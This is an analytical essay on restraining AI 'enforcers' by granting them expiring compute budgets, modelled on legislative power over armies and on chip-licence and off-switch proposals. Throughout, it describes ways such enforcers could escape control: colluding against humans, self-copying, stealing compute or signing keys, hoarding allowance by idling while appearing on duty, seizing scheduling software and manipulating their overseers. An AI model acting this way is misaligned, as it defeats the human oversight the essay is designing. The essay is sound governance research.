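# Human-Held Budgets as a Check on AI Enforcers

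## AI enforcers and the proposal to fund them on human terms

An AI enforcer is an AI system, usually one of many copies, whose job is to detect, block or shut down harmful AI systems. Nobody yet runs a full police force of this kind, but companies have begun to give parts of the work to AI, and some writers expect that people will soon have little alternative. Such a force would need to be restrained, as armies do, and one proposal is to control it the way legislatures control armies. Humans would grant the enforcers the computing power, electricity and money they run on for a limited period at a time, and would refuse to renew the grant if the enforcers misbehaved. The US Constitution similarly forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time.

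### Why anyone proposes AI police

The idea of AI enforcers predates the current generation of AI. In a passage quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni wanted to divide AI into operational programs, which do the work, and "AI Guardians", which audit the operational programs and keep them within the law. The guardians would have to grow smarter as the operational programs did. They thought humans might have "little choice but to draw on AI to check AI". Some later proposals go much further, up to the single superintelligence in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, which would only keep the peace.

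The case for AI enforcers rests mostly on speed and volume. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares it to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. AI systems can now discover a huge range of flaws in important software, so developers have to use AI to find and patch those flaws in time, and auditors may come to need it to catch faster, subtler fraud. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which language models copied themselves to other machines and the copies could do the same, so shutting down one machine may not end an incident.

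Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a more dramatic version of the speed argument. He points out that the number of generations is what matters for evolution, and that AI systems could pass through millions or billions of them in one human lifetime. That figure comes from a story he labels hypothetical, and present systems are nowhere near it. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. At three months to a year per cycle, that gives between 25 and 120 AI generations for each human one. The case for enforcers doesn't depend on Hendrycks's figure, because it requires only attacks that move faster than a human security team can follow, and those have already happened.

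In July 2026 a system of autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was already separating the company's security signals from daily noise, and the correlation between several of those signals exposed the break-in. Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents took hours to rebuild the timeline, identify the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys, work that would usually take days.

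In the attack on Hugging Face, AI did the detection and analysis, which is perhaps half of an enforcer's job. The company's teams worked around the clock to close the security hole, rebuild the affected machines and revoke credentials. The detection also wasn't especially quick. One agent had been inside the system for about two and a half days before it carried out the more than 17,600 actions of the main attack, according to *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

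Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on its own hardware, and it advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance. This seems like good security advice, but it also means that defenders have a good reason to want enforcers that no outsider can cut off, which is awkward for a proposal that depends on somebody being able to do so.

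*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency had listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents.

None of this settles whether the AI police would be safe. Planned Obsolescence describes a case in which one AI company gets so far ahead that no other system can defend against its models. If that company were Anthropic, people might have to rely on its Claude models to protect them from Claude. Law enforcement and the military would depend on a single supplier and on any loyalties it had trained into its models.

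### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

The closest published precedent for the budget idea is a short passage by Hendrycks on what he calls an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective that holds the monopoly on legitimate violence. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour AI systems that are good at spreading themselves, even when this harms humans. He calls such systems selfish, whether or not they act with intent, and proposes the Leviathan as one of several countermeasures.

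Hendrycks starts from a world of many AI agents, each pursuing its own goal with no authority above them. Giving every agent a good goal would not be enough, for the same reason that fishers can empty a fishery that none of them wants to see empty. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that early humans escaped rule by the strongest individual through a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which weaker members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, using weapons to offset differences in strength. Cooperating AI systems, with human help, could similarly restrain a power-seeking AI. Incentives and regulation may help prevent a malicious AI from emerging, but Hendrycks thinks such a Leviathan is the best protection against one that already exists, since laws matter little when nobody enforces them.

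The coalition works only as long as no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and power tends to concentrate. AI systems that can cooperate well enough to subdue a rogue can also collude against humans, which Hendrycks says would be catastrophic. In his account, a Leviathan replaces the risk from a single agent with a systemic risk. He finds it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less risky than one powerful AI, but he offers no estimate, and the judgement depends on the goals really differing.

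He concludes that, because of the danger of collusion, the Leviathan cannot be fully independent of humans and must have a symbiotic relationship with them. His model is reef-building coral, which gives algae a protected place to live and the compounds they need for photosynthesis, and receives as much as 90% of the organic material they produce. He admits that humans, unlike coral, would have little to offer advanced AIs, so people would have to create the dependence on purpose. One way would be to make the AIs' copying and spread highly dependent on humans. His example is to program AIs so that human wellbeing is essential for them to function properly.

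Hendrycks doubts that this dependence would last. AI systems could do many things more efficiently without humans, so the dependence is a handicap, and variants without it would spread in a competing population. He thinks evolutionary pressure may eventually undermine any such artificial arrangement. He still thinks it could help in the short term, until relations between humans and AIs stabilise and people know better how to proceed.

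His example puts the dependence inside the AI's own program, where an edit could remove it. A budget would put it in chips, power lines and accounts that humans hold. That looks more secure, since an AI can't alter a power station as easily as a line of code. But his objection would still apply if the enforcers could find other chips, power and accounts.

Lo and Zhao trace the hope that dependence will produce good behaviour to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would probably treat people kindly because they could not exist without them. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, dependence favours helpful behaviour only when humans direct their support to the AIs that behave well, and when AIs cannot easily do without that support. If helping humans merely makes humanity richer or more capable, every AI lineage benefits, including those that contributed nothing, so the helpful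 ones have made a sacrifice for no advantage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly concludes that proposals to govern AI through chips and data centres give humans leverage only while the AI still needs them.

The comparison with military budgets has not been developed much. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) lists the power of the purse among many devices for controlling frontier AI, citing the English Bill of Rights of 1689 and the US Constitution, but it applies the device to the owners of capital who finance AI companies. *Resourced Authority* (2026) comes closer, modelling a metered compute budget that a vote of backers releases to an AI agent once support passes a threshold. However, it covers deployed agents in general, and an agent that books freight or writes code poses a different problem from one whose job is to overpower other AIs. Most of the evidence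 on budgets for enforcers therefore comes from armies, banks and other kinds of AI systems, and applying it to enforcers requires an inference each time.

### Terms

Compute is the processing power that AI systems run and train on. Its unit here is the accelerator-hour, which is one specialised AI chip working for one hour. An instance is one running copy of an AI. A lineage is all the copies and successors that share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or a training recipe.

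Lo and Zhao use "instance" slightly differently, to mean a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A large model then counts as several instances, and the size of an AI population is measured by the compute it uses, so a cap on compute also caps the number of enforcers. Enforcers from the same lineage share weights and often infrastructure. A flaw in one is therefore probably present in all, and a thousand of them may offer little more independent judgement than a single officer.

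A grant is a fixed amount of a resource given for a stated purpose and a limited time, such as a set number of accelerator-hours to monitor the networks of a country's banks from January to March. The purse-holder is the human institution that decides whether to make, renew or withdraw the grant. The proposal does not depend on whether this is a legislature, a regulator or an international agency.

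### How a budget differs from other controls

Cutting a system's budget to zero stops it, just as an off switch would. But a system funded by an expiring grant also stops if nobody acts, so those who want it to continue have to make the case for renewing the grant, whereas a system with only an off switch keeps running until someone makes the case for stopping it and decides to use the switch.

A budget can also be reduced by degrees. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats cutting the power as the machine equivalent of a life sentence, though people can turn a wrongly convicted machine back on. It treats a limit on kilowatt-hours or compute as the lesser, graduated penalty, and adds that outsiders can measure how much compute an AI has used even when they cannot follow its reasoning. All of this assumes, as the paper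 acknowledges, that people keep control of the power outlets. An off switch is faster than a budget. A grant that runs until March does not stop misconduct in January unless the funder can withdraw it early, so a sensible design would have both a budget and an off switch.

A rule of conduct, such as one forbidding an AI enforcer to disable a hospital's computers without human approval, has effect only if the enforcer follows it or something else compels it to. In the second case, the question is who polices whatever compels the enforcer. A budget limits how much an enforcer can do, whatever its dispositions. But it doesn't control what the enforcer spends it on, so an enforcer with a small grant can still do something forbidden.

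Another option is to replace the enforcer with a different model, as when a government dismisses a general. The new model inherits the office's resources and, if it comes from the same lineage, may inherit the fault as well. A budget cut shrinks the office no matter which model fills it.

### The six conditions

For a budget to restrain AI enforcers, six things have to be true.

1. Grants really expire. If a grant renews itself, or if enforcers can live on unspent reserves, the purse-holder has to act in order to stop them, and the budget has turned back into an off switch.
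2. Humans can tell whom to cut. A cut that falls equally on well-behaved and badly behaved enforcers gives neither kind any reason to behave well. In the model of Lo and Zhao, human support that fails to distinguish the two never favours good behaviour at all.
3. Enforcers have no other supply. An enforcer that can earn, rent or seize compute elsewhere loses little when a grant ends.
4. The rules hold in emergencies. Enforcers are most valuable in the middle of an attack, which is also when a purse-holder will feel the strongest pull to waive the limits.
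5. Humans can manage without the enforcers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation can retain legal authority and physical access to a system and still find it hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions lower the cost of stopping.
6. Enforcers do not resist. Resistance need not involve force. *Resourced Authority* singles out manipulation of the voters by the very system they govern as its central open question.

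The check fails if any one of these conditions fails, because each failure is enough to leave the enforcers running against the budget-holder's wishes or to make the threat of a cut empty. Strict expiry dates don't help if the enforcers have their own data centre, and an accurate record of misconduct doesn't help a government that is afraid to switch its enforcers off. Each condition need only be met to some minimum degree. Lo and Zhao find one threshold for how accurately humans must direct their support, and another for how far AIs can restore themselves before the incentive disappears.

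Requiring all six conditions to hold at once is demanding. If each held with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53% of the time. The conditions are not realistically independent, and the links between them probably make matters worse once something has gone wrong. A purse-holder that cannot manage without its enforcers will renew every grant, whatever the expiry date. A long emergency can create that dependence, and enforcers that have built up a private supply of compute during the emergency can resist more easily when it ends.

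## How legislatures control armies through money

The practice that the proposal borrows began in England, after two kings had kept peacetime armies without asking Parliament. Charles II had about 5,000 regular soldiers on his own authority. James II raised the number to 30,000 and paid them out of the civil list, the income meant for the royal household and civil government. These figures come from Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 26* (1787), a newspaper essay urging Americans to ratify the US Constitution. After James lost the throne, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it unlawful to raise or keep a standing army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

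### Annual permission in Britain

Parliament found a way to enforce its ban on unapproved armies more or less by accident. In March 1689 a regiment loyal to James mutinied at Ipswich while waiting for ships to Flanders, and set off home to Scotland. Nobody could lawfully punish the soldiers, because the Petition of Right of 1628 barred military courts from trying soldiers in peacetime England and the ordinary courts had no power to punish mutiny. Parliament responded with the first Mutiny Act, which let courts-martial punish mutiny and desertion with death. The Act came into force in April 1689 and expired that November.

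Parliament limited the later Mutiny Acts to a year at a time. If it had let one lapse, the soldiers would have kept their muskets, but their officers would have lost the legal power to make them obey, and the Crown could not have held the army together for long. The Bill of Rights required Parliament's consent for a standing army only in peacetime, but the expiring acts gave Parliament control over the army in wartime too. The British check therefore applies to command as well as money. The nearest equivalent for AI enforcers would be access rights that expire along with their compute.

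The Mutiny Acts ended in 1879, when Parliament moved their rules into other statutes, but it still regularly renews the law governing the armed forces. Parliament renews the Armed Forces Act through full legislation every five years, most recently in 2021, and approves an order each year in between to keep it in force, as defence minister Lord Coaker explained in the *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025), published by Parallel Parliament. The next renewal must become law by December 2026. The Commons sent the bill to the Lords on 23 June, according to UK Parliament (2026), and it would extend the act to the end of 2031.

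The yearly vote has become routine. A speaker in a July 2025 debate, recorded on Parallel Parliament, noted that a small Commons committee usually debates the renewal order before the whole House approves it. A renewal that nobody expects to fail exerts little pressure from year to year, but it preserves the power to refuse.

### Hamilton's case for a two-year limit

The US Constitution lets Congress raise armies but forbids it to fund them for more than two years at a time. Some Americans wanted a stricter rule. Pennsylvania and North Carolina had declared in their own constitutions that standing armies "ought not" to exist in peacetime. Hamilton preferred a modest rule that people would keep. He thought the state declarations were useless because a legislature would treat them as advice as soon as it believed it needed troops, and he pointed out that Pennsylvania's already had.

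The two-year limit requires only that Congress debate, at least once every two years, whether to keep an army, and then vote on it in front of the voters. Congress can't give the president permanent funds for the army, even if it trusts him. Hamilton expected the opposition party to make the most of every debate, and the state legislatures to raise the alarm if anything looked wrong.

He also argued that a plot would take too long to stay secret. An army large enough to threaten the country's liberty would have to grow in stages, so the conspirators in Congress and the executive would have to stay united through several elections without anyone exposing them. The army's growth would reveal the plot, since nobody could explain a huge army in peacetime.

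This part of the argument is weaker for AI enforcers. Raising and training a regiment takes months, while an operator with spare chips could double the number of running copies in an afternoon. By Lo and Zhao's count, a two-year grant would span two to eight AI generations. Grants would therefore have to be much shorter, and somebody would have to measure the size of the force, because extra copies of a program are not visible the way extra barracks are.

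Hamilton's critics objected that a president with a force large enough to frighten the public could use it to get supplies, and would no longer need Congress's money. Hamilton asked in reply how a president could come to have such a force in peacetime. He conceded that if a war or rebellion had made it necessary, this was "one of those calamities for which there is neither preventative nor cure", but he thought such an emergency very unlikely in a united America. The objection applies directly to AI enforcers, because the reason to build a large force of them would be a serious threat from other AI systems, so the situation Hamilton thought unlikely may be the normal one.

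### The parts of an army grant

Besides setting when a grant expires, legislators can limit what it is spent on, sometimes narrowly. A 1976 American defence spending law barred the use of its funds for any activity involving Angola except intelligence gathering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970 Involving U.S. Military Forces* (2007). Legislators might use the same kind of clause to fund an AI enforcer to watch a network but not to enter anyone else's.

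Legislators can also cap the number of personnel. In December 1974 Congress limited the US presence in South Vietnam to 4,000 people after six months, at most 2,500 of them military, and to 3,000 after a year, at most 1,500 of them military. Such a cap depends on an honest count. The Mutiny Act of 1703 punished "false musters", in which officers padded the list of soldiers, and extended the powers of five commissioners who examined the army's accounts. Budget-holders who cap the number of AI instances would need similar commissioners with access to the machines.

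The last part is a prohibition on spending without a grant, and its effect depends on its wording. A government obligates money when it commits it, such as by signing a contract, and spends it when it pays the contractor. The law that ended US combat in Indochina in 1973 forbade both. It also covered money "herein or heretofore appropriated", so the Pentagon could not keep fighting on funds left over from earlier years. Congress had reason to be careful, because the Defense Department had asked to move $430 million from other programmes to pay for operations in South-East Asia, including the bombing of Cambodia. A compute grant would need similar wording to bar the use of leftover accelerator-hours and hours borrowed from another project.

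Even a careful spending prohibition needs someone to enforce it. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) describes US appropriations law as allowing very broad delegations to the executive branch and as often exempt from judicial review. Courts may therefore be unable to rule when an official breaks a spending law.

### The lapse rule, and Prussia's missing one

A lapse rule determines what happens when a grant expires without renewal. The activity might stop, continue at last year's level, or shrink to a protected core. Congress chose the last option for Somalia in 1993. After the deadline, money could still pay for guarding American diplomats and citizens and for a few noncombat advisers, but not for the wider operation. If there is no written rule, the side that controls the soldiers and the treasury will probably decide what happens.

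Under the Prussian constitution of 1850, parliament voted on the budget, but the ministers answered to the king. In the early 1860s the liberals, who dominated the elected chamber, blocked an army reform that King William I wanted. In September 1862 the king appointed Otto von Bismarck to head the government. The constitution required the king and parliament to agree on a budget but had no provision for a failure to agree. Bismarck claimed that this was a gap in the law and that the king had the right to fill it, an argument German lawyers call the *Lückentheorie*, or gap theory.

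The government then spent money for four years without a lawful budget, over parliament's objections. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, Bismarck won over many of the liberals, and parliament passed an indemnity law that approved the military spending after the fact.

A written lapse rule would have removed Bismarck's legal argument, but it might not have stopped him, because the people who ran the treasury and the army took their orders from the king. The constitution even barred the army from swearing an oath to it. AI enforcers would raise the same problem if the data centre operators answered to someone other than the people who control the budget. Victory also made it easy for the legislature to forgive the earlier illegal spending, which it did in the indemnity law. If an AI enforcer stopped a major attack using compute that nobody had granted, a legislature might well forgive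 that too, and the next expiry date would then be a weaker limit.

Restrictions can expire, just as funding can. The Angola clause of 1976 belonged to an annual spending law and would have expired with it, so Congress put a second ban into permanent law a few months later. A rule that an enforcer must never break shouldn't be written only into a temporary grant, unless the enforcer's ability to act ends with the grant.

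### The American record since 1970

The best evidence on whether funding cutoffs work comes from the U.S. Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations* (2007) lists 22 proposed funding restrictions on operations in Indochina, Somalia and Kosovo between 1970 and 1999. Seven became law, and fifteen failed after a recorded vote.

These totals need some adjustment. Several of the failures were earlier versions of measures that later passed, and four of the seven laws repeated a single 1973 decision. The list also includes the 1974 limit on personnel in South Vietnam, although the Service elsewhere calls it a non-funding measure. That leaves four separate decisions.

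| Year | What Congress did | Where the operation stood |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Barred money for sending US ground troops or advisers into Cambodia | Ground troops had left by 30 June 1970, but US bombing continued |
| 1973 | Barred money for combat in or over Indochina from 15 August | Troops had left Vietnam by March; the bombing of Cambodia was still going on and stopped on the deadline |
| 1974 | Capped US personnel in South Vietnam | The troops had left more than a year earlier |
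| 1993 | Barred money for most operations in Somalia after 31 March 1994 | US forces were still there |

Only the 1973 decision clearly ended an operation in progress, and it probably prevented another. President Nixon had privately promised South Vietnam's president "swift and severe retaliatory action" if the North broke the ceasefire, and the law left him no money for it. The laws of 1971 and 1974 made it harder to reverse withdrawals that had already happened. Somalia is harder to judge because the Service records the cutoff but not whether the administration had already decided to leave.

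Congress also cut off funds for operations in Somalia and Rwanda in September 1994. The Rwanda law took effect only a week before its deadline, so that operation was probably ending anyway.

Congress never cut off money for the ground war in Vietnam while large numbers of troops were fighting there. It kept funding the war as the number of American troops there fell from 539,000 in June 1969 to 21,500 in January 1973. The Senate twice rejected the McGovern-Hatfield amendment, which would have used funding to force a withdrawal, by 55 votes to 39 in 1970 and 55 to 42 in 1971.

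The 1973 cutoff shows that the power of the purse comes from putting limits in bills that a president needs for money. A president loses little by vetoing a ban on its own, but if he vetoes one of these bills, he loses the money too. On 27 June Nixon vetoed a spending bill that contained a ban on combat in Cambodia and Laos. On 1 July he signed two laws with a wider ban, one of which was the stopgap law that funded the government in the new fiscal year. The ban took effect on 15 August, which gave him six more weeks of bombing.

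Measures that didn't restrict funding had less effect. Congress repealed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, the legal basis for the Vietnam War, in January 1971, but the fighting continued for two more years. Two amendments later that year called for withdrawal without setting a deadline, and their practical effect is unclear. As of 2007, Congress had never used the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law meant to limit presidents' use of force, to compel an unwilling president to withdraw troops. The Congressional Research Service concluded in January 2007 that control of funding was generally Congress's most effective tool. In May it wrote, more cautiously, that cutoffs "may have been" more effective than the alternatives. Neither assessment could include a count of the times a president changed course because he expected a cutoff.

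For the AI proposal, this record has a serious limitation. Nearly all of these measures were meant to restrict money that Congress had already granted or was about to grant, and each needed a new law that the president could veto. Congress never let the army's funding run out. Refusing to renew a grant is easier, because one chamber can do it by not voting for the money, but there is little American evidence on how that would go. The closest case is Somalia, where the law allowed spending until a fixed date and permitted an extension only if the president requested it and Congress approved.

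Legislatures find it hard to refuse money for forces already in action, as the Kosovo war showed. In April 1999 the House voted 249 to 180 to bar funds for sending ground troops to Yugoslavia without specific approval, but the bill never became law. On the same day, a resolution supporting the air war failed in the House on a 213 to 213 tie. About three weeks later, Congress approved billions of dollars for the operation anyway.

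### An executive that refuses to spend

Legislatures can also lose control when the executive withholds money they have granted, which Americans call impoundment. Nixon did this repeatedly, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel an appropriation must now ask Congress, and may freeze the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the spending has to resume.

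The act has no provision for a request that arrives with fewer than 45 days left in the fiscal year. The money stays frozen until the year ends and then expires, a manoeuvre known as a pocket rescission. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that this reverses the usual default, so that if Congress does nothing, the spending is cancelled rather than released.

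In 2025 President Trump used a pocket rescission to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026), the Supreme Court let the cancellation stand after finding, at an early stage of the case, that the plaintiffs probably could not sue, and it did not decide whether the tactic was legal. On 25 September 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year and with the House away until November, Trump announced the cancellation of another $810 million. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled by President Trump* (2026) reports that about $567 million of it came from programmes that had served refugees, asylum seekers and other non-citizens.

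On 29 September the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, told lawmakers that Trump could not lawfully withhold the money after it expired the next day. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (2026) also reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, expects the courts to have the final word. Republican leaders had earlier declined to bar such requests in the last quarter of the fiscal year. A Democratic bill would require the White House budget office to release funds at least 90 days before they expire.

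None of the cancelled money was for the army, but a budget for AI enforcers would have the same weakness. Suppose a legislature pays for enforcers to monitor every powerful AI system in the country, including the government's own. An agency that disliked the monitoring could delay handing over the chips until the grant expired, and the enforcers would never run. Shorter grants make this easier, so they need a fixed schedule for releasing the chips and a court or auditor that can compel their release.

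### What the army model assumes

In all of these cases, the legislature was restraining a king or a president, and through him the army he commanded. With AI enforcers, both the operator and the systems themselves may need restraint. An agency or company would run the systems, much as a president commands an army, but they might also act in ways their operator did not order. A spending law can bind the agency without affecting the systems, unless their compute stops.

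The model also depends on soldiers being citizens. They have families among the people they might be told to fight, they expect to return to civilian life, and some of them would refuse an unlawful order or leave if their pay stopped. Even so, they may stay loyal to the government, as the Prussian army did when it kept serving one that had no lawful budget. AI enforcers have none of these ties. Copies from one lineage would also be likely to obey or refuse together, so whoever controls the budget could not count on a split among them.

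Hamilton's argument relies on elections too. Voters can punish legislators who keep an oversized army, and an opposition party has a reason to tell them about it. A technical regulator or a company's board would face neither pressure unless somebody created a substitute, for example by publishing each funding renewal and giving an independent critic the right to contest it. Electing the people who control the budget isn't enough either, since in Prussia the king could dissolve parliament and his ministers did not depend on its support.

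Finally, this check relies on the fact that an army cannot print money, and it weakens whenever the army or its commander has another income, as James II did with his civil list. In the 1980s, after Congress cut off funds for Nicaraguan rebels, Reagan administration officials raised money for them from private donors and secret arms sales to Iran. Compute is harder to create than money, because nobody can print an advanced chip. But it may be easier to steal for an enforcer whose ordinary work includes breaking into computers.

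## What a withdrawable budget for AI enforcers would contain

Parliament's written end date for its army held because the people who ran the treasury and the courts respected it. A grant to AI enforcers would need an end date that holds even if the operator or the enforcers try to ignore it. Whether it holds depends mostly on which resources the grant covers and what stops the machines when the date arrives.

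The case for using computing power this way comes from work on regulating AI developers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy and share. Regulators can find large clusters of chips, deny users access to them and measure their output, and only a few companies make the advanced ones. The tools they considered included remote shut-off and a rule that several parties must approve a risky training run, though they warned that some ideas in the field still needed basic research. Their focus was on companies and governments that build AI, not on AI enforcers.

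### The items in a grant

Suppose a legislature funds AI enforcers to watch the networks of a country's banks from January to March, and the work needs 1,000 AI chips running day and night. The main item in the grant would be 2.16 million chip-hours for running the enforcers over those 90 days.

The grant would also set an amount of electricity. If each chip draws 700 watts, as NVIDIA's H100 does, 1,000 of them use about 1.5 million kilowatt-hours in the quarter, not counting cooling. Cutting the power would stop everything else in the building too, so the electricity figure is mainly useful as a second count of the chips. If the operator reports 1,000 chips and the meter shows enough power for 2,000, the purse-holder has caught the operator in a false count.

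Network access is different because enforcers don't use it up. The grant would name the bank networks the enforcers may enter, and their credentials would expire on 31 March along with the compute. Otherwise an enforcer that found another machine to run on after its grant ended could still enter the banks' networks.

Money is the riskiest item, since it can buy all the others. A purse-holder can avoid the problem by paying for power and software directly, which leaves the enforcers with no money to spend after the grant ends.

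### Why copying and training need tighter limits

The enforcers use up running compute as they work. If a grant covers March, monitoring stops at the end of the month unless the budget holder grants more. Copies and trained models, however, remain after the grant ends.

Copying a model's weights takes hardly any compute, so a budget of accelerator-hours barely limits how many copies are made. If each running copy needs eight chips, the 1,000 granted chips can run only 125 at once, but any of those could still send the weights to a machine outside the grant, where somebody could run them later. The grant therefore needs a cap on running copies and a list of the machines that may store the weights.

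Training creates a new model, and refusing next quarter's money does not remove it. The new model may also behave differently from the one the purse-holder agreed to fund. A grant meant for running a model can easily cover a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. If each of the 1,000 chips performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the H100's speed, together they would pass 10^22 in under three hours and 10^24 in under twelve days. Over the full quarter, the grant would cover nearly 8 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24.

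Real training runs don't keep chips at full speed, so these times are too short, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Even so, enforcers whose budget was measured only in hours could train a successor by neglecting the banks for a few weeks.

Scher and colleagues chose their thresholds to prevent superintelligence, and a purse-holder could be much stricter with its enforcers. It could set their training allowance at zero and make people apply for a separate grant each time they wanted to train a replacement. Someone would then have to distinguish training a model from running one, which is also where Scher and colleagues would begin their monitoring. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest metering the data that moves between chips, but running one large model across many chips can also produce heavy traffic.

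A blunter method is to slow the connections between chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes limiting this bandwidth so that users can't join chips into a cluster big enough for the largest training runs. It also describes splitting the power to start such a run among several parties, each with its own cryptographic signature. Slow connections would suit enforcers that run on a few chips each but hamper any that need many chips at once, and people may want those most.

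### Operators and cloud accounts

The simplest place to enforce a limit is the data centre, where staff can shut down the machines or cut the power without any new technology. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls direct physical control the most straightforward way to govern compute. Operators have also begun to get tools for controlling AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. In late September 2026, NVIDIA introduced a program that sets boundaries for agents, along with a guard system that runs on separate chips. According to SMARTmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*, the company claims that the guard can isolate a straying agent within milliseconds. The guard would make a good off switch, but an operator would still have to set it to act when a grant ends.

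The operator can also override the limit. An agency that runs enforcers in its own data centre can leave them on after the grant has ended, much as Bismarck's government went on spending, and the purse-holder would have to send in the police or go to court. An enforcer that gained control of the operator's scheduling software could do the same without anyone's permission. The purse-holder is therefore safer if it owns the building or hires an operator with no stake in the enforcers' work.

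A cloud account, through which a customer rents computing power over the internet, expires more naturally, because providers already stop the service when a prepaid balance runs out. But the provider can extend credit, a third party can top up the balance, and the customer can open an account elsewhere. The US government has faced this problem with human customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

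### Licences inside the chip

A licence built into the chip would work even if the operator was unwilling to stop the machines. Petrie proposes putting thousands of tiny circuits, which he calls security blocks, all over each AI chip. Each block controls some small but essential function, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. To keep working, it goes through the following steps:

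1. The block generates a random number and sends it out to whoever authorises use of the chip.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use an old licence twice.
3. The block checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer has wired into the chip, and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

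The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a chip that someone had disconnected from the internet and shielded. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the functions beside them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

This comes closer than any other control to a grant that really expires, but because the allowance counts operations, a chip running at a tenth of its normal speed can make three days' allowance last a month. Enforcers could build up a reserve by idling while they appear to be on duty. The licence therefore needs a date as well as a quantity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a licence for existing chips. A regulator or treaty partner signs the licence,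 which carries an expiry date and can be delivered on a physical drive if the chips are offline. The chip would then need a clock that its owner can't turn back. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie, suggests detecting tampering by comparing the several clocks that AI chips probably contain.

With chip licences, the power to override moves from the operator to whoever holds the signing keys. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups in separate places. Both dangers are greater when the chips run AI enforcers, because the enforcers would be good at breaking into computers and might want the keys, and the rogue systems they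 hunt would gain from destroying the keys.

NVIDIA opposes any such mechanism. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". In August 2025 its security chief, David Reber Jr., compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a failed American encryption scheme of the 1990s whose back door became a weakness, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. NVIDIA sells chips worldwide, so it has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers. Reber's warning about single points of control still applies to the office that issues the licences, however many blocks each chip contains. His complaint that such controls leave users powerless is weaker here, because the operator of a publicly funded enforcer would openly accept the licences as a condition of the grant.

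As of late 2026, nobody uses expiring licences to control AI enforcers, and the components that exist are used for other purposes. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. This example shows that chip licensing works commercially, though the customers have little reason to attack it. In *'Kill switch'*, Sharma (2026) found no widely documented case of a chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation.

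NVIDIA has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. When announced, it was optional and could read data from the chips but not change how they ran. In November 2026 the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips to install the software, so that they can prove to American inspectors where the chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. A purse-holder could use software like this to count chips, but not to stop them.

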